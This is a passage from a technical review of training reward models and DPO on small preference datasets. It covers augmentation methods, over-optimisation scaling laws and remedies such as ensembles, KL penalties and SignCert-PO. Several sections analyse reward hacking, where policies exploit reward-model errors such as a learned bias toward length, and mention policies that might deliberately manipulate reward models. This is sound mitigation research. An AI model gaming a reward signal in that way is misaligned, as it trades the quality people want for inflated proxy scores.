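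If a feature is missing from the list, collecting more comparisons cannot add it. When GPT-3.5 rates "helpfulness", its own judgement also replaces much of what the human labels were supposed to supply. With 13 prompts per answer, a million training episodes would require 13 million model calls.

### Artificial pairs in embedding space

Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, keep the small head on frozen embeddings but train it on more pairs. Their method, LENS, creates new embeddings instead of new answers, so nobody has to generate text or label it. They started with 1,000 human comparisons from either HH-RLHF or Stiennon's Reddit summaries, and used embeddings from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

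LENS first trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each embedding from 4,096 numbers to a small cloud of points in 16 dimensions and learns to rebuild the embedding from any point in the cloud. Its training loss is

reconstruction error + β · KL divergence from a standard bell curve − γ · distance between the preferred and rejected clouds.

The KL term keeps the compressed space smooth, and the last term pushes preferred and rejected answers apart. LENS then adds a little random noise to each compressed point, keeps the most plausible results and expands them back into full embeddings. Each new embedding made from a preferred answer is also labeled preferred, and LENS pairs it with original and new rejected ones. A small network then learns rewards from the real and artificial pairs together.

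The table shows the results when each reward model picked the best of 16 answers. A gold reward model, Skywork, scored the picks in place of people. In the 8× columns, artificial pairs make the dataset eight times its original size.

| Method | HH-RLHF, 1,000 pairs | HH-RLHF, 8× | Summaries, 1,000 pairs | Summaries, 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | 1.43 | 2.20 | 0.78 | 1.48 |
| New text, whole model trained | 1.49 | 1.93 | 0.69 | 1.23 |
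| New text, small head only | 1.43 | 1.73 | 0.78 | 1.11 |
| Noise added directly to embeddings | 1.43 | 1.46 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Just doubling the dataset with LENS gave scores of 1.86 and 1.25. LENS did better than the text-based methods even though those methods had their new answers labelled by a reward model trained on more than 100,000 comparisons. It also took 0.2 hours to make its pairs, compared with 3.6 hours for text. Noise alone achieved almost nothing, as the bottom row shows, which suggests that the gains come from the compressed space. The amount of noise also matters. In tests at four times the original dataset size, the score peaked at 1.96 and fell to 1.63 with too little noise and 1.51 with too much.

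LENS does not replace real comparisons. With only 100 seed pairs, fourfold augmentation raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93. That is far below the 1.43 reached with 1,000 real pairs and no augmentation.

Tao and colleagues also offer a theorem about when augmentation helps. Their bound on the error after augmentation, divided by the bound without it, is roughly

1/√k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρ · N^(1/2 − p),

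where N is the number of seed pairs and k is how many times larger the augmented dataset is. The exponent p describes how fast the autoencoder's reconstruction error falls as N grows, and ρ compares the bias of artificial pairs with ordinary sampling error. Augmentation helps if the ratio is below 1. As k grows, the first part shrinks towards zero and the second approaches ρ · N^(1/2 − p), so a large enough k helps whenever that quantity is below 1.

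With the measured values, p = 0.26 and 1/ρ = 2.73, the condition is N^0.24 < 2.73, which holds only for N below about 66 pairs. The paper reverses the inequality and gives the condition as N greater than about 66, which would be the right direction only if p were greater than 0.5. At the 1,000 pairs used in the main experiments, the formula gives a ratio above 1 for every k, and so predicts that augmentation would do harm. The measured gains still stand, because the formula compares upper limits on the error, not the errors themselves. Fourfold augmentation raised the score at every size tested, from 100 to 50,000 pairs, but the theorem does not explain why.

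### Reward models that reason before they judge

The reward models so far turn an answer into a number in one step. A generative reward model instead uses the language model's ability to write to give its verdict. In the simplest version, it reads two answers and predicts the letter A or B. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) compared this design with a standard scoring head after training both on 40,000 and on 400,000 comparisons. The head did better on pairs from the same source as its training data, but the generative model did better on RewardBench, which comes from elsewhere. Adding a stage without labels, in which the model was trained to write two different answers to each prompt, brought its RewardBench accuracy to 11 points above the standard head's. The labelled stage still used up to 400,000 comparisons.

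More recent models write out their reasoning before choosing between replies. In the example of the South African president, such a model could write down who holds the office, identify the reply that names the wrong person, and then choose. It would need the human labels only to learn that correct names matter, since it can already produce the name itself.

*GFRIEND* (2025) samples chains of reasoning to find more preference relationships in a small preference set. It then grades how strong each preference is and trains on the graded pairs with a version of DPO. The resulting few-shot reward models performed about as well as models trained on large datasets. According to *ReasonGRM* (2025), the quality of the reasoning affects how well the reward model judges, so its method filters out poor reasoning before training.

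*GRAM-R²* (2025) reduces the need for written explanations more than the need for comparisons. It uses about 40,500 examples with reasons to train a model that explains existing preference labels, then has that model write reasons for a much larger set. Learning to explain a choice takes less data than learning to make it. But a model trained to justify any label may write a persuasive argument for a wrong one, and training on that argument would reinforce the error. *GRAM-R²* is also weak evidence about what a few hundred labels can do, because it starts with 40,500 examples, and *GFRIEND* remains the most direct test of that question.

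### When the model's knowledge points the wrong way

A language model's prior knowledge reduces the number of comparisons needed only when it agrees with the preferences being taught. If it conflicts with them, people have to provide extra comparisons to counteract it.

Pretraining on forum votes helps with some kinds of judgment more than others. On questions with definite answers, the largest WorldPM model improved steadily as it trained on more Stack Exchange votes. On tests of taste, including human votes from Chatbot Arena, more votes brought no lasting improvement. Wang and colleagues suspect that style is the reason, because their models relied less on length as training continued, while some judges prefer long answers. They also used the pretrained models to choose among 256 answers and had two automatic judges score the results. Scores from one judge, whose instructions asked for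 concise answers, kept rising up to about 10 million training pairs. The other judge had no such instruction, and its scores for the largest model peaked at 600,000 pairs.

Alignment training can also remove distinctions that a small preference set depends on. Galatolo and Beloucif compared models' activations before and after alignment. On standard preference datasets, the distance between the average activations for preferred and rejected answers grew by up to 40%. On PRISM, which records the choices of people from many backgrounds, that distance shrank or disappeared. They didn't measure how many labels were needed, but the result suggests that a developer with 500 comparisons from an under-represented group should try the pretrained model as well as the aligned one.

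## How far a model can be optimised against a reward model fitted to little data

Training a policy against a reward model usually improves its answers at first. Past a certain point, the reward model's scores keep rising while the quality people would see in the answers levels off or falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking. Policies tend to reach a lower peak quality when the reward model is trained on fewer comparisons.

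### How selection picks up errors

A reward model's score for an answer can be thought of as the answer's true quality plus an error. An answer may come top of a batch because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and usually both are partly true. Gao and colleagues work out the simplest case, in which quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves. On average, the real share of any gain in score is

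Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

For a reward model with 65% accuracy and a correlation of 0.45 between its scores and quality, the share of a gain in score that is a real gain in quality is 0.45², or about 0.2. When it picks the best of 16 answers, the winner's score is 3.9 standard deviations of quality above average, but the real gain is only 0.8 standard deviations.

This effect makes gains smaller than they look, but it cannot make quality fall, because quality that rises only a fifth as much as the reward model's score is still rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training pairs. For example, if the longer answer was always better in the training comparisons, the reward model learns to give points for length. The policy then writes longer answers than any the labellers saw, and keeps gaining points after the extra length has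 stopped helping.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy reward model with 12 million parameters scored increasingly large batches of answers, and the highest-scoring answer in each batch was selected. With 10 answers, this was "A sponge", which is correct. With 100, it was an answer about tornadoes, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold reward model's score from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model therefore makes mistakes too, and a clear pattern appears only when the scores are averaged over many prompts.

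### The curves for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues measured how the gold score changes with d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one. If R is the average gain in gold score, their results fit

best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d).

The coefficient a describes how fast quality rises at first, and b describes how fast over-optimisation reduces the gain. Both depend on the reward model and the training method. The team chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

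The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, a − 2b·d, is zero. That happens at

d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b).

The maximum score occurs at a distance of a/(2b), which one caption in the paper wrongly gives as the maximum score itself. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers, and the gain is 1. If b doubles to 0.5, the peak moves to 1 nat, or about 6 answers, and the gain halves. A developer who still picked from 150 answers with this worse reward model would gain nothing.

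The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gain is b·d. The curve can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning uses much more divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a safe limit for one method does not carry over to the other. Gao and colleagues found that the two methods behaved much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, and that reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

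The team varied the number of comparisons used to train the 12-million-parameter proxy. Above the threshold of about 2,000, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. However, a and b did not vary regularly enough with the amount of data to fit a formula, so these results cannot be used to predict the peak for a set of, say, 1,000 comparisons. There was weak evidence that two reward models with the same validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, even if one is larger and the other was trained on more data.

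A larger policy did not over-optimise sooner. The gold scores of policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, although the larger policy had less to gain. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which they did not think their GPT-3-era models could do.

### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

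*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* provides a formula for the effect of data. The largest gain a policy can achieve grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence budget in nats. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. Once K is larger than log M, further optimisation cannot help without more comparisons.

The proof describes a simplified world with a fixed stock of possible answers. Each answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of these answers admissible. People compare M pairs of answers, chosen without knowing the rewards or the prompt to come, and the policy uses their labels to pick an admissible answer. The reference model picks without regard to reward. In this world, no policy can beat the reference model by more than

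σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The bound combines two separate limits. One comes from the divergence budget. A standard inequality states that, for any function f, its average under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence from the old distribution plus the logarithm of the old average of e^f. Taking f to be t times the gain in reward, for any positive number t, gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

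The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). For best-of-16 sampling, where K is 1.84 nats, this bound is 1.92σ. Selecting with a perfect judge gains 1.77σ, so the bound is fairly tight.

The amount of preference data also limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are admissible for a new prompt. The labels provide no information about any other answer, so choosing one gives no gain on average. The policy therefore can't do better than choosing the best of the 2pM admissible answers in the data. By a similar calculation, the expected maximum of that many draws from a normal distribution is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean. If p is 1%, 1,000 comparisons include about 20 admissible answers, which limits the expected gain to about 2.5σ, however large the divergence budget.

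The paper also proves that a policy can get close to this upper bound. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers uses up the M comparisons and ranks all the answers. For each new prompt, the policy draws about e^K of the admissible answers at random and picks the highest ranked. When both budgets are large, its gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. The same growth rate holds under Bradley-Terry label noise, but it may take more comparisons to appear.

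The main weakness of the theory is its assumption that comparing two answers reveals nothing about a third. Real reward models are useful because they generalise to answers nobody has compared. The fraction p stands in for this generalisation, but nobody can measure p for a real dataset.

### What the experiment tested

The researchers tested the formula with their 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. They fitted proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to sets of 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 answers from a fixed model, used the proxy to choose among them, and recorded the highest average gold score over all batch sizes. They repeated the test with noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, and with a method that reweights the sampled answers to imitate KL-regularised training.

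A curve of the form a + b√(log M), where a and b are new constants, fitted the results with R² between 0.95 and 0.99. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, its R² was 0.992, and faster growth fitted worse, with R² of 0.803 for growth with √M and 0.571 for growth with M.

The results hardly distinguish √(log M) from plain log M, which scored 0.990 in the same test and did slightly better with noisy labels. After rescaling, the two curves differ by at most about 4% of their range between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noiseless labels, however, the square root fitted the results for the larger proxies better, by a small but statistically significant margin.

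The experiment is least informative about small preference sets. Every prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest set covered only two prompts, whereas a real project would normally spread 600 comparisons over hundreds of prompts. The team also trained the reward model on each comparison only once, in batches of 600, so the smallest set produced a single update. A developer who used 600 comparisons well could probably get a better result than the experiment did with its smallest set. The team used no human labels and trained no policies, but lists both as future work.

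### How large the divergence budget should be

If the ceiling grows as √(log M), extra comparisons raise it slowly. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons doubles log M from 6.9 to 13.8, which raises the ceiling by a factor of √2, or about 41%. A developer with 1,000 comparisons could in principle achieve 71% of the gain that a million would allow. Extra data helps more if each comparison bears on few future prompts. With p at 1%, the full bound rises by 80% over the same range.

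In theory, the divergence budget should be about log(pM) nats, where M is the number of comparisons. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one adds risk with no prospect of gain. Because p is unknown, the budget's rate of growth with M is more useful than its value. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies another 0.69 nats, and a tenfold increase justifies another 2.3. In best-of-n sampling, the number of answers to choose from can therefore grow in proportion to M.

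The numbers should not be applied directly to reinforcement learning. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained a summariser whose gold score peaked at roughly 100 nats. This is well above log M, which is only 12 to 15 for the 116,000 to 2.3 million comparisons they used.

The theory also explains why gains stop, but not why quality falls. The proof assumes a reward model that scores each answer by its expected gold reward given the labels, so an answer with no comparisons gets the average score. Optimising further against such a model could never lower quality on average. Real reward models, however, give high scores to unfamiliar answers without good evidence, and most remedies try to stop the policy exploiting this.

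### Early stopping and KL penalties

The simplest remedy is to stop training before quality falls. In experiments, the gold model's scores show when to stop, but a developer would need new human comparisons at several points during training. Distinguishing a 55% win rate from an even split takes about 400 comparisons, so a single check could use up much of a small labelling budget.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses an automatic detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop optimising. With an ordinary reward model and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy, this method gave higher win rates than a KL penalty, with GPT-4 as the judge.

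When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty acted like early stopping, halting the policy earlier on the same curve without improving the curve. They caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings, and a later experiment gives some reason to doubt that it holds generally. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) stopped every training run early, based on its win rate. A 3-billion-parameter policy still beat reference answers more often with a tuned KL penalty (52.8% of the time) than without one (44.2%). GPT-4.1 Nano supplied both the training labels and the final judgements.

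A penalty strong enough to prevent over-optimisation can also prevent much of the improvement, because it limits good changes as well as bad ones.

### Reward-model ensembles

In 2023, researchers tried to measure a reward model's uncertainty by training several and checking where they disagreed. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same comparisons. The members differed only in the random starting weights of their scoring heads and the order in which they saw the data. The team tested three ways to combine the scores:

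- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement.

Suppose the five members of the ensemble give one answer scores of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0, and all give another answer 1.2. The first answer has the higher mean, 1.4 to 1.2, but only because one member gave it 3.0. The second answer ranks higher if we use the lowest score, 1.2 to 0.9. It also ranks higher under the variance rule with λ = 0.5, 1.2 to 1.08.

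A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the comparisons, and 25% of the labels were flipped to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% without the flipped labels and by 70–75% with them. The two cautious rules eliminated over-optimisation, but taking the mean did not when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, and the policy improved much less.

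Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

cautious reward = −β log(average of e^(−r/β)).

Here β is the weight of the KL penalty in the training objective. The average is taken over the reward model's uncertainty about r, which an ensemble approximates. A very large β gives the mean score, and a β near zero gives the lowest. In between, the formula is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. A developer who lowers the KL penalty should therefore also penalise disagreement within the ensemble more.

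None of these rules can correct a mistake that every member of the ensemble makes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found several kinds of reward hacking that persisted because all the members made similar errors. Ensembles worked better when their members had been pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning, but separate pretraining did not eliminate reward hacking. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, its errors converge to whatever bias its members share.

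Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the size of the remaining error. If J members' errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their mean has variance

σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Averaging five reward models with independent errors reduces the error variance to 20% of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 60%, and adding more models cannot bring it below 50%. The remaining error matters more when there are more answers to choose from. The paper's bound on the quality lost by picking the wrong one of n answers grows with √(log n).

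The scores from an ensemble of reward models cannot on their own reveal an error that all the members share. If every member overrates long answers by the same amount, the scores look exactly as they would if long answers were better. Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as new human judgements. This is a particular problem for a small preference set, because every member learns from the same few hundred choices and will probably pick up the same accidental patterns.

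More recent results for ensembles are mixed. Ono and colleagues compared several remedies on summaries and AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The table shows how often the gold model, here Skywork, preferred the trained policy's answer to a reference answer. The ensemble used the variance rule with three reward models, each smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size similar.

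| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 37.8% |
| Single reward model | 21.0% | 66.9% | 26.9% |
| Ensemble of three | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.3% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 48.6% |

On summaries, the ensemble did worse than a single reward model with all four policies tested. Using larger members did not help the Pythia policy. On AlpacaFarm, the ensemble prevented most of the damage but produced little improvement.

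### Changing the training update

The method in the table's last row, SignCert-PO, estimates how reliable each score is from a single reward model. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and the update makes those with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. The worst mistakes happen when the reward model puts an answer on the wrong side of the average. SignCert-PO therefore calculates how far the weights of the reward model's last layer would have to move to put the answer on the other side:

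radius = (distance of the score from the average) / (distance of the answer's features from the average features).

The update multiplies each answer's influence by 1 − ε/radius, where ε is the assumed error in the weights. With ε = 0.1, an answer with a radius of 0.5 keeps 80% of its influence, and one with a radius of 0.1 has none. Answers with a smaller radius push the policy in the opposite direction.

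On the Pythia summaries, SignCert-PO kept the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers at around 60%, while in ordinary training it dropped towards 50%. The final gold score was higher than the peak of ordinary training, so even perfect early stopping would not have done as well. But when Ono and colleagues cut the KL penalty to 0.001, the gold score collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. The method helped most with the least data, but the smallest dataset in this experiment had 116,000 comparisons, so nobody knows how well it would work with 1,000.

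Ackermann and colleagues suggest that over-optimised policies often settle on narrow peaks in the reward, where a small change to an answer would sharply change its score. Their method, gradient regularisation, penalises steep gradients to steer training towards flatter regions. Without a KL penalty, it raised the 3-billion-parameter policy's win rate to 59.2%, compared with 52.8% for the tuned KL penalty. With smaller policies, the advantage was only 1.6 points. In three complete runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, it helped most when the reward model was weak, so it may be useful when preference data is limited.

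The paper acknowledges that its method could favour a broad region where the reward model is consistently wrong. A general preference for long answers might well be such an error.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) makes best-of-n sampling more cautious too. Instead of always choosing the top-scoring answer, its method selects randomly in a way that limits how much more likely any answer can become. Ordinary best-of-n sampling got worse as the number of answers grew, but this version did not. The paper also proves that the best achievable reward depends on the reward model's average squared error and on how often the original policy produces good answers.

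### Collecting new comparisons between rounds

All these methods work with a reward model that never sees how the policy has changed. The alternative is to train for a while, collect comparisons of the new policy's answers, and fit the reward model again. Gao and colleagues use their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, the total gain increases by

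b · d · log k.

This assumes that a and b stay the same and that the distances add up. The formula predicts diminishing returns, with the second round adding 0.69·b·d and the fourth only 0.29·b·d.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested iterated RLHF with preferences on only 1,000 instructions per round, which makes the study unusually relevant to small preference sets. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy for four rounds, using preference labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, the gold score collapsed at divergences above about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive at those divergences, although some over-optimisation remained. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

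Fitting the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far worked best. But a reward model fitted only to the latest round's comparisons also did much better than the first one, so new comparisons helped even when the amount of training data stayed the same. Wolf and colleagues did not test whether collecting all four rounds' comparisons at the start would have worked as well.

Restarting the policy from the original model in each round was the most reliable choice. When training instead continued from the previous round's policy, a policy that had already over-optimised often failed to recover, even with a better reward model.

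## Training directly on the comparisons without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy's own probabilities to the comparisons, without reinforcement learning. In principle it has the same optimal policy as RLHF, because Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the same KL-regularised objective. But with a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons, the two methods can produce quite different policies, and most of the evidence suggests that a reward model learns more from each label.

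### From the objective to the loss

Written out in full, the earlier solution to the KL-regularised objective is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) over every possible answer y. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute this sum for a language model, because it covers every text the model could write.

Rafailov and colleagues avoided the problem by solving the formula for the reward:

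r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The reward is therefore β times the log ratio of the two models' probabilities, plus a term containing Z(x), which depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt.

In the first example, flea summary A had a reward of 0.2 and B had 1.2. The reference model wrote them equally often, and at β = 1 the best policy wrote B 73% of the time. The log ratios are log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 for B and log(0.27/0.5) = −0.62 for A. Each is lower than the original reward by log Z = 0.82, so the difference between them is still 1.0.

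The DPO loss for one comparison is therefore

−log σ(β log(π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x)) − β log(π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x))).

This is the reward model's loss with the score replaced by β times the log ratio, a quantity called the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, implicit rewards can express any preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model. If the policy is flexible enough and the data are unlimited, DPO loses nothing by omitting the reward model.

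### One comparison under DPO

Before training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so both log ratios are zero, the predicted probability is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69 for every comparison. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the log probability of the chosen summary B by 5 nats and lowers that of A by 5 nats. The implicit rewards are then 0.5 for B and −0.5 for A. Their difference, the margin, is 1, so the predicted probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31.

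A change of 5 nats multiplies a probability by about 148. In a 48-token summary, making each token about 11% more likely is enough to produce that change.

Each update pushes the chosen answer's log probability up and the rejected answer's down, with a strength of β · σ(−margin). In the example, the strength falls from 0.05 at the start to 0.027 at a margin of 1. As in reward model training, pairs the model ranks wrongly get the strongest push. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to produce degenerate text.

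The loss depends only on the margin, so it would be just as low if B fell by 5 nats and A by 15. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) notes that the implicit reward of chosen answers does sometimes fall during training. The lost probability then goes to answers that nobody compared, which may be better or worse.

DPO also does not directly make good answers more likely if they are missing from the data, according to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025). Both flea summaries were partly wrong, and training on the choice of B over A does not by itself make a correct third summary more likely. In reinforcement learning, the policy could write that third summary during training and the reward model would score it, although the score might be wrong.

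### Why a few comparisons invite overfitting

Widening the margin between the two log ratios always lowers the loss, however wide the margin already is. A single label doesn't show that other people might have chosen differently, so the best fit to that label alone is to predict it with complete certainty. At β = 0.1, reducing the loss on one comparison to 0.05 requires a margin of about 30 nats.

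In a large dataset, a policy that becomes too certain about one pair will probably fit similar pairs with the opposite label worse, which limits how certain it becomes. But a set of 500 comparisons contains few similar pairs, and a model with billions of weights can memorise every label separately.

A reward model can overfit in the same way, but its mistakes do not change the policy until someone optimises against it. The developer can first measure its accuracy, then use that to choose a KL penalty or the number of answers for best-of-n sampling. DPO fits the labels and changes the policy in the same step. The coefficient β sets how many nats a given margin requires, but does not stop the margin from growing. Held-out comparisons can show when to stop, but they leave fewer labels for training.

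### Does DPO need more labels?

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, derived bounds on how far each method's policy falls short of the best one. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d_R features and that the policy's log probabilities depend in a similar way on d_P features. Leaving out constants and a term caused by the KL penalty, the shortfall with n comparisons is about

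RLHF: √(d_R / n)

DPO: d_P / (βn).

If RLHF and DPO use the same number of features, d, the RLHF bound is lower than the DPO bound until the number of comparisons, n, exceeds d/β². With 4,096 features and β = 0.1, that threshold is about 410,000 comparisons. Nika and colleagues conclude that RLHF does better when n is smaller than d, and DPO does better when n is much larger.

However, the bounds are of little use for small sets. Rewards in this model lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can fall short by more than 1, but with 1,000 comparisons and 4,096 features, even the lower bound is about 2. Also, when β is the best choice for the amount of data, the two bounds shrink at the same rate, so they would differ only if the number of features differed.

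Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that DPO can need more data than a reward model even when the number of features is the same. A reward model scores a finished answer, while a policy has to generate the first word before the rest exists. The right probability for that word therefore depends on how good each possible continuation is and how likely the reference model is to write it. As a result, a reward that depends on only a few features can require a policy that depends on nearly all of them.

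They prove this for a task with two-word answers. The first word's reward depends on k of d features, and the second word's on just one. The policy's weights for the first word must also account for the value of every second word that could follow. The average squared error in the learned reward differences is then of order

reward learning: k log d / n

DPO: d / n.

Shi and colleagues cite *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* for evidence that 4.2–7.5% of features matter in practice. With d = 4,096, that is 172 to 307 features, and log d is 8.3. DPO's error is then only about 1.6 to 2.9 times the reward model's, ignoring constants that could easily be larger than this factor. Both errors are inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, n, so DPO would need 1.6 to 2.9 times as many comparisons to match the reward model.

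Real projects do not meet the conditions for even this modest advantage. To reach k log d / n, reward learning must consider every possible set of k features, which is impractical. Shi and colleagues also analyse a practical alternative that penalises large weights, but its error bound is larger, at √(k log d / n). Their proof that DPO cannot do better than d/n applies when n is at least of order d², or about 17 million comparisons here. With that many comparisons, the practical method's error bound is roughly 40 to 50 times larger than d/n, so it does not show an advantage over DPO. Ordinary reward models use neither method. Razin and colleagues object that the construction needs non-standard reward models and an estimator tailored to one particular reward.

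Shi and colleagues' experiment is more relevant to small preference sets. They used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human judgements about which answer is better and which is safer. They trained the language model either with DPO or as an ordinary reward model, using the same training settings, and every model fitted at least 85% of its training labels. As the number of comparisons fell, the reward model came to outperform DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of judgement.

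This result supports the general claim, but not the theorem's explanation for it. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-2 Large's feature vectors have 1,280 dimensions, so the lower limit on DPO's error would apply only with at least about 1.6 million comparisons. The experiment also compared only how well the two kinds of reward fit preferences. It did not test whether a policy trained on the explicit reward would have given better answers than the DPO policy.

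### How well implicit rewards predict preferences

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares implicit rewards with ordinary, explicit reward models on larger datasets. The researchers trained both kinds on one dataset at a time, then tested them on new pairs from the same source and from five other sources. The table shows their results averaged over three base models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

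| Training data | Source of labels | Same source: implicit | Same source: explicit | Other sources: implicit | Other sources: explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 22,000 | People | 79.0% | 77.7% | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| HH-RLHF, 115,000 | People | 72.3% | 71.6% | 63.1% | 66.8% |
| UltraFeedback, 340,000 | GPT-4 | 78.8% | 80.5% | 65.4% | 67.9% |

The implicit reward and the explicit reward model were about equally accurate on pairs from the same source as the training data. On pairs from other sources, the explicit model was more accurate over 90% of the time. Across five settings where the test data differed from the training data, the implicit reward was less accurate by 3% on average and by 7% at most. It also did worse when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when only the model writing the answers changed.

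The implicit reward was sometimes more accurate. For a 2-billion-parameter model trained on Arena votes, it was about a point more accurate on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, both labelled by GPT-4. Even the smallest training set in this study was far larger than the ones this report considers.

Razin and colleagues looked for the cause. An explicit reward model scores the hidden representation of a whole answer, which mostly reflects the answer's meaning, while an implicit reward adds up the log probabilities of particular tokens. Training that makes one word more likely takes probability from other words that would fit in the same place. For example, if the chosen answers begin with "Yes", answers that begin with "Sure" may lose reward, even though they mean the same thing.

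In a controlled test, the researchers wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases of the same answers, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time because they had learned to prefer particular words.

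The team also proved a simplified version of this result for one-token answers and fixed representations. In that setting, an implicit reward never ranks tokens unseen in training better than chance, but an explicit reward model can.

The results were less one-sided with realistic data. The results in the next table are averages over six base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. RewardMATH pairs correct solutions with incorrect ones.

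| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs from the same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from the same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

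Implicit rewards did worse when the wording changed but the task stayed the same, and as well or better when the task itself changed. The fifth row probably exaggerates the difference because RewardBench's mathematics pairs contain formatting clues.

The advantage on unfamiliar tasks is also uncertain. Lin and colleagues tested a different 2-billion-parameter model on RewardBench's reasoning questions. With UltraFeedback as training data, the explicit reward scored 83% and the implicit reward 72%, but with Arena votes, the implicit reward scored higher, at 74% to 62%. Training settings may explain part of the disagreement between the studies. Lin's implicit rewards scored 75–82% on new UltraFeedback pairs, compared with 65% in Razin's experiment, although the models differed.

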